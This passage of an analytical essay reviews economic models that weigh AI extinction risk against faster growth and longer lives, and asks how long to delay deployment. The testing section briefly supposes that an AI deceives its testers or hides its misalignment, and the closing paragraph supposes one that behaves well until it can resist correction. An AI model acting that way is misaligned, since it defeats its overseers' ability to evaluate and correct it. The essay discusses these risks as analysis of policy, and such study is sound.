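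A longer horizon favours the gamble if there is no ceiling, because the gap between the fast-growing future and the slow one widens every century. A ceiling lets the slow future catch up. When γ is 2, the nurse accepts slightly more risk than the minister because she lives to enjoy the years when the gap is widest, whereas the trustee also counts all the later centuries, when the gap has almost closed.

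This result is compatible with the extension with 2% growth, which made patient planners with log utility more cautious, because success in the present model speeds up growth for ever. In the extension, growth returned to 2% when the AI stopped, so each year of running it brought a lasting but fixed gain.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner put similar questions to a similar planner and reach much more cautious answers. In their central case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. The planner should then develop AI only under these conditions:

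| Danger that comes with AI | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|
| A chance of immediate extinction | Below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | At least 196 years away |
| A 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, then a chance that an AI nobody can correct kills everyone in year 50 | The later chance is below 1.2% |
| A yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a limit | The limit is below 0.009% a year |
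| A yearly risk that rises with the logarithm of consumption, without limit | Never |

(A sentence beside one of their tables gives the first figure as 0.0028%. That must be a slip, because the table itself and the paper's summary both give 0.28%.)

The first three conditions are nearly the same result in different forms. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so certain extinction in that year is as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. At a 0.2% rate, certain extinction would have to be more than 3,500 years away. A planner with log utility and a 3% rate would accept certain extinction after 42 years, which is within the nurse's expected lifetime, or very nearly. That result seems to be an argument against combining log utility with a 3% rate.

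Jones's formula gives a p* of about 10% when growth is 10% and γ is 1.5. Growiec and Prettner assume three times as much growth but get only 0.28%. Their estimate is lower because of the value they put on life. They set welfare at zero when consumption falls to subsistence level, and the figures in their tables fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. An American consumes close to that many dollars' worth a year, which would put subsistence at about one dollar a year.

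On that scale, v is about 430 when γ is 1.5, and people have already reached 99.5% of the highest possible welfare before AI arrives, so growth can add almost nothing. But a v of 430 implies that Americans value a life at nearly $700 million, some 70 times what their behaviour suggests. If v is 6 and everything else in the central case stays the same, the break-even risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. That is still much less than a log planner would accept, which supports the direction of Growiec and Prettner's argument. But a γ of 1.5 alone does not imply that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone deploys it.

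They also write that a more patient population would tolerate a higher chance of immediate extinction. In their table, this clearly holds under log utility, where the tolerable chance rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the tolerable chance mostly falls instead, for example from 0.28% to 0.08% at γ = 1.5. The table of horizons above shows the same reversal.

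Growiec and Prettner then ask how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk. Even under log utility (γ = 1), she would give up 87.5% in every future year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, a cut that size sets people back only about seven years. The figure is also for complete safety, which nobody knows how to achieve. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion seems much more secure than its figures for tolerable risk, because it holds even with γ at 1, where the planner is far more willing to gamble than at the paper's central value of 1.5.

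### The assumptions under strain

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". His second model instead calculates the highest risk people should accept, p*, and leaves the actual risk open, so readers can compare this cutoff with outside estimates. The AI Impacts survey's median of 10%, for example, is well below the cutoff with γ near 1, about equal to it at 1.5, and twice the cutoff at 2. Anyone who accepts the survey's median therefore needs to know γ quite precisely to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

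Nobody knows the right value for the elasticity of marginal utility. Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2 reasonable, while *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts the measured value at around 1.5. The British Treasury uses 1, which does little harm when officials appraise a railway, but anyone who used it to weigh faster growth against extinction would accept more than one chance in three of killing everyone. The estimates come from people choosing among ordinary incomes and ordinary risks, so they can't show what life would be like at 55 times present consumption, when there might be goods that nobody has yet thought of wanting.

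The formula also gives implausible results at low levels of consumption. With γ at 2, it assigns a negative value to life for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, yet many people live on less and want to go on living. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that v probably shouldn't fall below 1, but on this curve it does at consumption under about $11,400. The curve may be a fair guide to the choices of average Americans, but it shouldn't be used to decide what risks the world's poor would take.

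The assumed growth may be too high. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones observes that automation has continued for 150 years while American growth has stayed at about 2%. Tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest of the economy. He told Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that a dramatic acceleration is one of two extreme scenarios. If AI raised growth only to 4%, p* in the second model would fall from about 36% to 12.5% under log utility, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. At that growth rate, a yearly risk of 1% in the simple model would be too high for every planner, including the one with log utility.

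Neither model includes the option of making AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and that his calculations apply once it can't. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a company that diverts computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, and finds that this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if AI is more dangerous. Neither reduction would reverse a decision based on Jones's cutoffs for 10% growth, but either would save a great many lives in expectation.

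In these models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, as Jones himself says, and this view would lower the acceptable risk. If a planner considered each percentage point of extinction risk twice as bad as the same share of separate deaths, all of Jones's cutoffs would halve.

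Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for the difference. A person who dies may leave children, but extinction leaves no one to continue the species. They suggest accounting for this with a higher discount rate. That works poorly for a one-time risk because a higher rate gives less weight to the future that extinction would destroy. With γ at 1.5, their own estimate of the tolerable risk hardly changes between rates of 3% and 5%. Changing how the planner values population would be better. harsimony tries this in a scenario where AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2%. The acceptable risk is 52% if value is proportional to population, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it rises even more slowly. The 36% figure depends on setting the starting population to 1, so these results show the direction of the effect better than its size.

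### Using the results

In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers used Jones's work to explain the stakes to a general audience. He disclosed their friendship and Jones's leave at Anthropic, and noted that both papers he used predate the leave. He put most weight on the argument that if more wealth eventually stops improving life much, even a small risk of extinction seems not worth taking to get it.

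A reader then asked whether slowing down would mean losing America's huge bet on AI. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) answers that people should become more comfortable with losing it, because the money invested is only a year or two of economic growth. He thinks the real stakes, good and bad, run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. This is a good reply to anyone worried about investors' losses, but it doesn't show that slowing down is right. The benefits it would postpone are also measured in quadrillions, so the choice still depends on p, γ and what happens if people wait.

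Jones's paper treats the log case as one end of a range, and he told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. Some readers, however, have taken the log result as a recommendation. The Ukrainian outlet Focus, in *"Приемлемая" 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* ("An 'acceptable' 33% probability of human extinction"), reported that Jones considers a one-in-three chance of human extinction acceptable.

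He does worry about who will choose the point on that range. He told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who may also feel that competition forces them to gamble. If one of these decision-makers had log utility and the public had a γ of 3, the decision-maker could accept a 30% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth, on behalf of people who would refuse a 2% chance.

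## Longer lives as a benefit of AI

Jones's low cutoffs for γ at 2 or 3 are based on the assumption that AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. With γ at 2, infinite wealth adds only 1 unit to the 6 that a year of life is worth today. An extra year at today's consumption adds another 6, because the ceiling on value applies to each year separately and doesn't limit how many years a person can live.

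Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive in a given year. If the nurse faces a death rate of m from ordinary causes and h from extinction caused by AI, her chance of living another t years is e^(−(m + h)t), so only the sum of the two rates matters. If AI brings an extinction risk of 0.5% a year but lowers her ordinary mortality by 0.5 percentage points a year, her odds of survival don't change, and she needs no extra wealth to compensate her.

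### Halving the death rate

Jones adds longer lives to his one-time gamble by assuming that successful AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year. People in the model have the same chance of dying at every age, so life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. The last column below applies his formula to a case he doesn't report, in which AI halves mortality but growth stays at 2%.

| γ | p* with 10% growth only | p* with 10% growth and halved mortality | p* with halved mortality only |
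|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 25% |

Longer lives alone justify a risk of 25% to 28%, whatever the value of γ. If every year of life is worth the same, the value of the future is proportional to 1/D, where D is the net discount rate ρ − b + m. Halving mortality lowers D from 2% to 1.5%, so V0/V1 is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the break-even risk is 1 − 0.75 = 25%. Ordinary growth adds up to 3 percentage points because people who live longer have more time to enjoy it.

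If AI halves mortality, the AI Impacts survey's median risk estimate of 10% is well below the break-even risk in every row, so the value of γ matters much less than when AI brings only growth. It is harder to say how much longer people would live. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast ten extra years rather than a hundred. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 110 gives a break-even risk of about 9% for γ = 2 and 10% growth, just below the survey's median.

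### Patience and a growing population

Without longer lives, patience makes Jones's planner more cautious when γ is above 1. With them, it can make her much bolder. He shows this for AI that delivers infinite consumption at once. These are his figures for γ = 2:

| Time preference net of births (ρ − b) | p* if mortality stays at 1% | p* if mortality falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
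| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |

A negative rate looks strange, but it needs only a birth rate higher than ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.55% and births add 1% to the population each year:

1. Without AI, deaths also run at 1%, so the population is constant and D is 0.55%. The future is worth 1/D, or 182 years of the present population's life.
2. With AI, deaths fall to 0.5%, so the population grows by 0.5% a year.
3. That growth almost cancels ρ. D drops to 0.05%, and the future is worth 2,000 years of the present population's life.

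Halving mortality raises the value of the future elevenfold. A planner who accepts this result must also believe that the population will keep growing for a very long time, because half the value of the successful future lies more than 1,386 years ahead, when there would be about 1,000 people for every person alive today.

Jones offers a second example to show that the fixed birth rate isn't driving the result. The same number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed span, and nobody discounts. Doubling the span eventually doubles the population, so a utilitarian comparing the two steady states would accept a risk of up to 50%. That risk is still very large, but it is well below 91% and still depends on twice as many people being alive at any time.

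If births fell as far as deaths, the population would stay the same size. D would then be the same with or without AI, and the patient planner's break-even risk would go back to 3.1%. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains that in a family line of constant size, a birth makes up for every death, so individual mortality drops out of the discount rate and only extinction risk is left. A trustee who only adds up years of life would value one 200-year life the same as two consecutive 100-year lives.

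Many people would disagree, because the first person loses something by dying that the second person's birth doesn't give back to her. Growiec and Prettner's "selfish gene" version of the model implies something similar for a different reason. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a birth only partly replaces a death, and longer lives keep some value even in a population of constant size. But using Jones's 91% requires defending a claim about population growth over millennia, which is much harder than defending a claim about medicine.

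### If longer lives would come anyway

Jones also assumes that mortality stays at 1% forever without AI, but other research might eventually halve it. The next table uses his formulas for γ = 2 and infinite consumption, but with the same medical advance arriving safely without AI after a delay. Growth without AI stays at 2%.

| When mortality halves without AI | p* if ρ − b is 1% | p* if ρ − b is −0.45% |
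|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 91% |
| After 100 years | 27% | 39% |
| After 50 years | 21% | 22% |
| After 20 years | 14% | 10% |
| After 10 years | 10% | 5% |

The patient planner is more willing than the impatient one to take the gamble only if the alternative is more than about 45 years away. If it is nearer, she is the more cautious of the two, as she was when AI brought only wealth.

Even the 5% in the bottom row assumes that births are a fixed share of the population. Under that assumption, ten years of higher mortality leave the population about 5% smaller, and it never catches up. If the number of births each year were fixed instead, the population would catch up within about a century. A trustee who gave equal weight to the next 1,000 years would then accept a risk of about 0.5% for the sake of the longer lives, and less over a longer horizon.

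### The comparison for people alive now

This uncertainty about births doesn't matter if we count only people already alive. Bostrom does this in his now-or-never comparison, which has a break-even risk of 97%. He assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That would raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400 (1 / 0.0007).

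If medicine added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 67%. But under Jones's curve for γ = 2, wealth can make each year at most a sixth better, which gives 43%.

Bostrom's first model has no time preference. Adding it gives p* = 1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ), with these results:

| Pure time preference | p* if 40 years become 60 | p* if 40 years become 1,400 |
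|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 81% |
| 1.5% | 21% | 61% |
| 3% | 15% | 44% |

The less living people discount the future, the more attractive the gamble on AI is to them, even if the population doesn't grow, because they would be risking the years just ahead for years that are mostly far off.

The later-anyway test also applies here. If the same medicine would arrive safely ten years later without superintelligence, 22% of people now alive would die before it came, at Bostrom's mortality rates. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to about 21%. It is 38% for a 20-year delay and 69% for a 50-year delay. For all three delays, the break-even risk is a little below the chance of dying during the wait.

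That chance varies a great deal between people. Bostrom's model treats everyone as equally likely to die each year, but a healthy forty-year-old has only a few per cent chance of dying within ten years. The nurse should therefore accept a risk of no more than a few per cent to avoid a ten-year wait, while a ninety-year-old patient on her ward might rationally accept almost any risk. Bostrom draws the same distinction and adds that poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. He thinks a policy that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster.

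The hope of a longer life may also influence the people building AI. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, says someone might build a thing that could wipe out humanity either because they think somebody else will build it if they don't, or because they think it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. He believes the first reason matters more to the AI companies, but says almost nobody discusses the second.

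### Objections to counting the years

The most obvious objection is that nobody has such medicine. Smith quotes the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who hopes that AI could double the human lifespan to 150. With that lifespan, the nurse would have 110 years left instead of 40, and her break-even risk would be 64%. Amodei points out that lifespans nearly doubled in the 20th century, but concedes that this came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, whereas the next doubling would have to come from slowing ageing. He also thinks people might then live as long as they liked, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

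Bostrom answers partly with the 20-year case, in which a modest gain still justifies a substantial risk. He also calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might reduce deaths from accidents and infections as well. But the calculation is so sensitive to very long lives that even a small chance of them can largely determine the result. Suppose success brings only a 1% chance of living 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves people with the same 40. Expected life after success is then 53.6 years, and the break-even risk is 25%. The method probably leaves something out if it justifies a 25% risk of death for so small a chance of a much longer life.

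One omission is that an extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even with a small bonus for winning. To allow for this, he uses health economics studies in which the value of living x years is roughly proportional to x^0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the break-even risk of death is 40%, and people are right to refuse the coin toss's 50% risk.

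The same curve has much less effect on the larger gain. A life of 1,400 years is still worth almost 14 times as much as one of 40, and the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 93%. For the 1% chance of a breakthrough, it falls from 25% to 11%. However, this type of curve sets no upper limit on the value of a life, and no one knows whether preferences about lives of ordinary length also apply to lives of a thousand years. If the nurse thought no remaining life could be worth more than twice her forty years, she should never accept a risk above 50% for any number of extra years.

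Some people put the limit much lower. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond seventy is not much better than reaching it. The nurse expects to reach eighty anyway, so she would gain almost nothing from a longer life, while a failed launch could take away the 30 years she still needs to reach seventy. People over seventy have little to gain or lose except in the quality of their remaining years. Bostrom agrees that anyone who holds this view should want to wait significantly longer.

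He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites research on hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those who were still alive a year later would give up even less. These patients valued their time highly even in poor health, which is good evidence against the idea that a life is full at seventy. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person's seven-hundredth year would be worth as much as her seventieth.

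Another objection concerns who would die. Bostrom says in a footnote that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would call the first a monstrous crime. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations also has a reason to think the second is worse, because it would probably end humanity.

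Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between choosing people to kill and allowing a technology to develop, and he points out that a world divided into the dead and the near-immortal would be terribly unequal, whereas extinction would affect everyone alike. The inequality is a fair reason not to equate the two cases. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because it may excuse a government that fails to stop a launch but hardly excuses a company that launches knowing the odds.

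One commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted that others would quote the paper's figures in support of acceleration, although the calculation sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom answered that he considers the view based on existing people's interests only one part of a more plausible position. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more reason than most to favour speed, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

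### Whether longer lives make people more patient

The comparisons so far change people's lifespans but not their patience. People who expected to live for centuries might care more about the distant future, if only because they would live to see it. They would also lose more by dying. A 1% chance of death takes an average of 0.4 years from the nurse, who expects to live another 40, and 14 years from someone who expects to live another 1,400. An additional risk of 0.07% a year would shorten the nurse's remaining life expectancy by about one year but would halve the other woman's, to 700 years. Someone might therefore gamble to gain a very long life and then become extremely cautious once she had it.

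Longer-lived people could also wait for superintelligence with less risk of dying first. Bostrom imagines that age-related decline is certain to fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. People could then delay its launch for 50 years while researchers made it safer, and face less risk of death over that time than they now face in ten years. The first five years would carry the usual risk, and the other 45 together would carry only as much as 4.5 years do today. This works only if the longer life doesn't depend on the launch. Someone who expects to live to 80 without superintelligence and to 1,400 with it has much more life to gain, but no more time to wait than anyone else.

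The best evidence on lifespan and patience comes from a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience* (Sunde, Falk and Hermle, 2026) matched each person's answers about choices over time with the remaining years that official life tables predict for someone of the same age, sex and country. It then tested, in effect, whether countries with a larger gap in remaining years between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds also have a larger gap in patience between them. Ten more years of life expectancy were associated with a modest increase in patience, about 16% of a standard deviation. The result hardly changed when the paper controlled for income, education, religion or the quality of institutions.

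They also found that patience falls steadily with age if one ignores life expectancy. Among people with the same number of years left, patience rises until about age 60. So older people may seem impatient because they have less time left, not because ageing itself makes them so.

However, the study can't show that longer lives cause patience. Sunde and colleagues say so, though Falk, Hermle and Sunde wrote in an earlier version that longevity "fosters" patience. Patient people may look after themselves better and survive longer. In the data, patience oddly rises again among people with very few years left, and a simulation with this kind of selection reproduced that rise.

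The spread of HIV treatment in Malawi comes closer to an experiment, because the treatment reached some places before others. Where it was available, people saved more and spent more on schooling, even those without the virus, apparently because they had become less afraid of dying early. But people who expect to live longer need more savings and get more use out of an education, so they may have changed their behavior without becoming more patient.

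Pure time preference and the chance of dying are also easy to confuse. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person with no time preference still discounts the future at a rate of roughly m + h, because she might not live to enjoy it. Halving her mortality from 1% to 0.5% makes her look more patient but doesn't change how much she values a later year that she lives to see. A planner who has already put the lower mortality into the formula for p* shouldn't also lower ρ without separate evidence that ρ has changed.

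The size of the effect provides a hint of such evidence. Falk and colleagues put it at five percentage points on the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed. If that is a yearly figure, survival alone can't explain it, because raising life expectancy from 40 years to 50 lowers the yearly chance of dying by only half a point. The other 4.5 points might be a real change in attitude or an unmeasured difference between the groups. The figure is also a poor guide to planners' rates. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year. Adding five points to the discount factor would lower that rate to about 25%, still 50 times the 0.5% that the Treasury assumes.

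Even if longer lives make people more patient, they may not make them more cautious. Sunde and colleagues found no significant link between life expectancy and willingness to take risks. The idea that long-lived people would guard their lives more carefully is therefore a reasonable conjecture with little support. The survey also compares lifespans that differ by decades, so it is weak evidence about people who expect to live for centuries.

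An AI that lengthened lives but left a continuing danger of extinction could also make people less patient. In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, a 0.5-point fall in mortality and a 0.5-point rise in extinction risk cancel out for a selfish person. For a family line of constant size, the fall in mortality makes no difference but the rise in extinction risk counts in full, so its discount rate goes up. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take the threat of extinction more seriously have less reason to invest in preventing it, because they expect less of a future to protect. The survey can't test this, because life tables record only the deaths of individuals.

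## How long to wait before deploying AI

The comparisons so far have mostly been between launching AI now and a fixed alternative, such as never launching it or getting the same AI safely ten years later. But nobody knows in advance when AI will be safe. Researchers may reduce the danger a little each year while people go on dying of other causes, so the decision is about how long to wait.

### When another year stops helping

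A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites among the earlier work on timing, gives a simple rule for how long to wait. The model covers only whether humanity survives. Humanity faces a background extinction risk of b per year until it deploys superintelligence, which either kills everyone, with probability p, or permanently removes the background risk.

1. Another year of waiting brings a chance b that something else wipes out humanity first. That matters only if deployment would have succeeded, so the year costs b × (1 − p).
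2. If safety research reduces the one-time risk at a rate s, the same year adds s × p to the chance of success.
3. Waiting is worthwhile while s × p is larger than b × (1 − p). The two are equal when p = b/(b + s), and that is the time to deploy.

Bostrom summarizes the rule as deploying when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here has to mean the chance of success, because if the risk itself fell by 10% every year, its proportional rate of decline would stay at 10% and never equal a background hazard of 0.1%.

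With those two figures, humanity should deploy once the one-time risk is just under 1%. Reaching that level would take about 38 years from a starting risk of 50%, or 22 years from 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, and cared only about its own survival, would deploy once the one-time risk fell to 8.7%, about 21 years before a planner who cared about all of humanity. Under this rule, waiting forever is never best, because even a small background risk would eventually destroy humanity.

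### A formula for people alive now

For people alive today, the main danger of waiting is dying before the AI arrives. Bostrom therefore replaces the background risk with ordinary mortality, and adds up the years that an average person can expect to live for each possible launch date. The best delay is:

t* = (1/s) × ln[p0(m0 + ρ + s)/(m0 − m1)]

Here p0 is the one-time risk of deploying today, and s is the rate of safety progress, so the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−st). The mortality rate is m0 before deployment and m1 after a successful deployment. ρ is pure time preference, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

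Under the formula, people should launch when the risk has fallen to a target of (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + s), and t* is how long that takes. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m1 at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is 0.105. With no time preference (ρ = 0), the target is then 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and at Bostrom's mortality rate about a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime. With ρ at 3%, the target is 15.1% and the delay is 11.3 years.

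These are his results without time preference:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 17 years |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
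| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(For the 31 years, Bostrom's table has 14.3. A commenter on LessWrong who rebuilt the model found the misprint.)

The best delay is short if safety research is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, or very fast, because the work is soon done. For a starting risk of 50%, the delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, if the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. The rate of safety progress is therefore as important as the starting risk, and estimates of that rate are even harder to find.

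### Why impatience can delay a launch or hasten it

Raising ρ from zero to 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. But if each year of life after a successful launch is ten times as good as a year before it, the same change shortens the delay from 9.1 years to 4.1.

If AI would make a person's life longer but no better, deploying it risks the years just ahead of them for a chance at extra years much later. The more impatient the person is, the less those later years are worth to them now, so the safer they would want AI to be before deployment.

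If AI also makes life ten times as good, each year of waiting delays that better life. A patient nurse hardly minds, because she can still expect 1,400 years of it if she lives to see a successful launch. If she instead discounts the future at 3% a year (ρ = 3%), a ten-year delay reduces the value of those years to her by about a quarter, so she will accept more risk to have them sooner.

If a year after the launch is q times as good as one before it, the target risk becomes:

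[m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q]/(m0 + ρ + s)

Impatience becomes a reason to hurry rather than wait when q exceeds 1 + (m0 − m1)/s. If the risk falls by 10% a year, life after the launch needs to be only 23% better. If it falls by 1% a year, life must be about 3.4 times as good. In Jones's growth model, a fourfold rise in consumption would make life 23% better under log utility. With γ at 2, no amount of wealth would, because welfare can't rise more than a sixth above its present level. Planners who disagree about γ could therefore disagree about whether impatience is a reason to hurry.

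A better future doesn't always justify launching AI immediately, because the better that future could be, the more people lose if they launch too early and die. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the target risk with ρ at 3% would be 34%, and people facing a 50% risk should still wait 3.6 years. Binder's rule gives the same limit if m0 + ρ replaces the background risk.

### A short pause once the system exists

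Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Before advanced AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, by which time the risk is still about 26%. In the model, waiting longer would harm existing people more than it helped them, because the risk would then fall at only 5% a year. Many people would still find it strange to call a time when the risk is 26% the best time to launch.

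For every starting risk from 5% to 99%, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom assumes that safety research slows down at these points, so the lengths mostly reflect the schedule he chose. The more reliable conclusion is that people should wait while safety research is going fast and stop waiting when it slows.

Bostrom also considers speeding up development. Suppose the system is five years away and the risk, now 50%, would fall by only 5% a year until then. In his model, it is best to build the system at once if possible and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The launch would still come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

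This strategy gives up several years of slow safety progress for faster progress later, and it works only if the developers stop when the system is ready. By then they will have spent a great deal of money, and their competitors may be close behind. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use up its lead taking extra precautions, but he estimates that the current lead is a few months.

### Tests instead of a date

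A planner who can test the system can choose the launch date as results come in. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it fails.

In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the middle period is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing raises expected welfare in both cases, because with it the long waits happen mainly when the system is dangerous.

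Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, so better ones could be worth more. He also warns that they are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The system could also deceive its testers, and if dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, the planner learns nothing from the tests. Haggstrom, discussing a different claim, says that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, and that present systems already show early signs of the awareness this would require.

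### Who is waiting, and how likely they are to die

The next table shows the best pause in the same scenario if mortality changes when the system becomes ready.

| Mortality during the pause | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 1/20 a year, ρ = 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Stays at 1/40, ρ = 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400, ρ = 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
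| Falls to 1/1,400, ρ = 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the risk of death is more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need years of trials before they save many lives, while nearly advanced AI could quickly make wars and bioweapons more dangerous. A LessWrong commenter objected that he never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend lives without superintelligence, although he says this would justify much longer delays. Bostrom replied without giving a probability, which leaves the objection unanswered. He said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

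The model assumes that everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, so its delays are too short for the nurse. Suppose her mortality rate is 0.15% at age forty and doubles every eight years, roughly as it does in rich countries. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and she has no time preference, her best delay is about 19 years instead of 9.4. With the same mortality curve, the best delay is about three years for an eighty-year-old and zero for a ninety-year-old.

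For humanity as a whole, too, a constant mortality rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Using that rate for m0 at the start of the wait lowers the target risk from 18.6% to about 6%. The formula as he applies it therefore overstates how urgent a launch is for people now alive, although their mortality will rise as they age.

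People may also care about how long their relatives would have to wait. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Learning from slow adoption

Bostrom's model has a single launch, but most technologies spread gradually from one industry to another. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that can learn about a technology's dangers while adopting it, and finds that adoption should begin slowly and speed up later.

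Learning can justify delay even when immediate adoption looks worthwhile. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits of 10 a year for ten years, and a 20% chance of doing damage of 300, which nobody could undo once the AI was in wide use. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If a year of small trials would show whether it is harmful, waiting would give up one year of benefits but avoid the damage, for an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

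Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth from the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the damage it might do is proportional to its productivity. In the example, suppose faster growth doubled both the total benefit and the possible damage but left the first year's benefit at 10. Waiting would still give up an expected benefit of 8, but it would avoid expected damage of 120 instead of 60. The 2024 published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds that this happens only if the damage is large.

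Firms that don't pay for all the harm they cause will not choose the best pace of adoption on their own. Rules that treat every industry alike help but are generally not enough, which seems reasonable because a mistake by an AI that writes advertisements is easier to correct than one by an AI that runs a power grid.

Gans (2024) describes their result as a precautionary motive for delay, but he also points out the drawbacks of uncertain regulation. He cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability law. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms early enough to limit them. Both approaches suit harms that first appear on a small scale. They offer less protection from an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist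 correction, because there might be no clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe.

### Pausing when the benefit is growth

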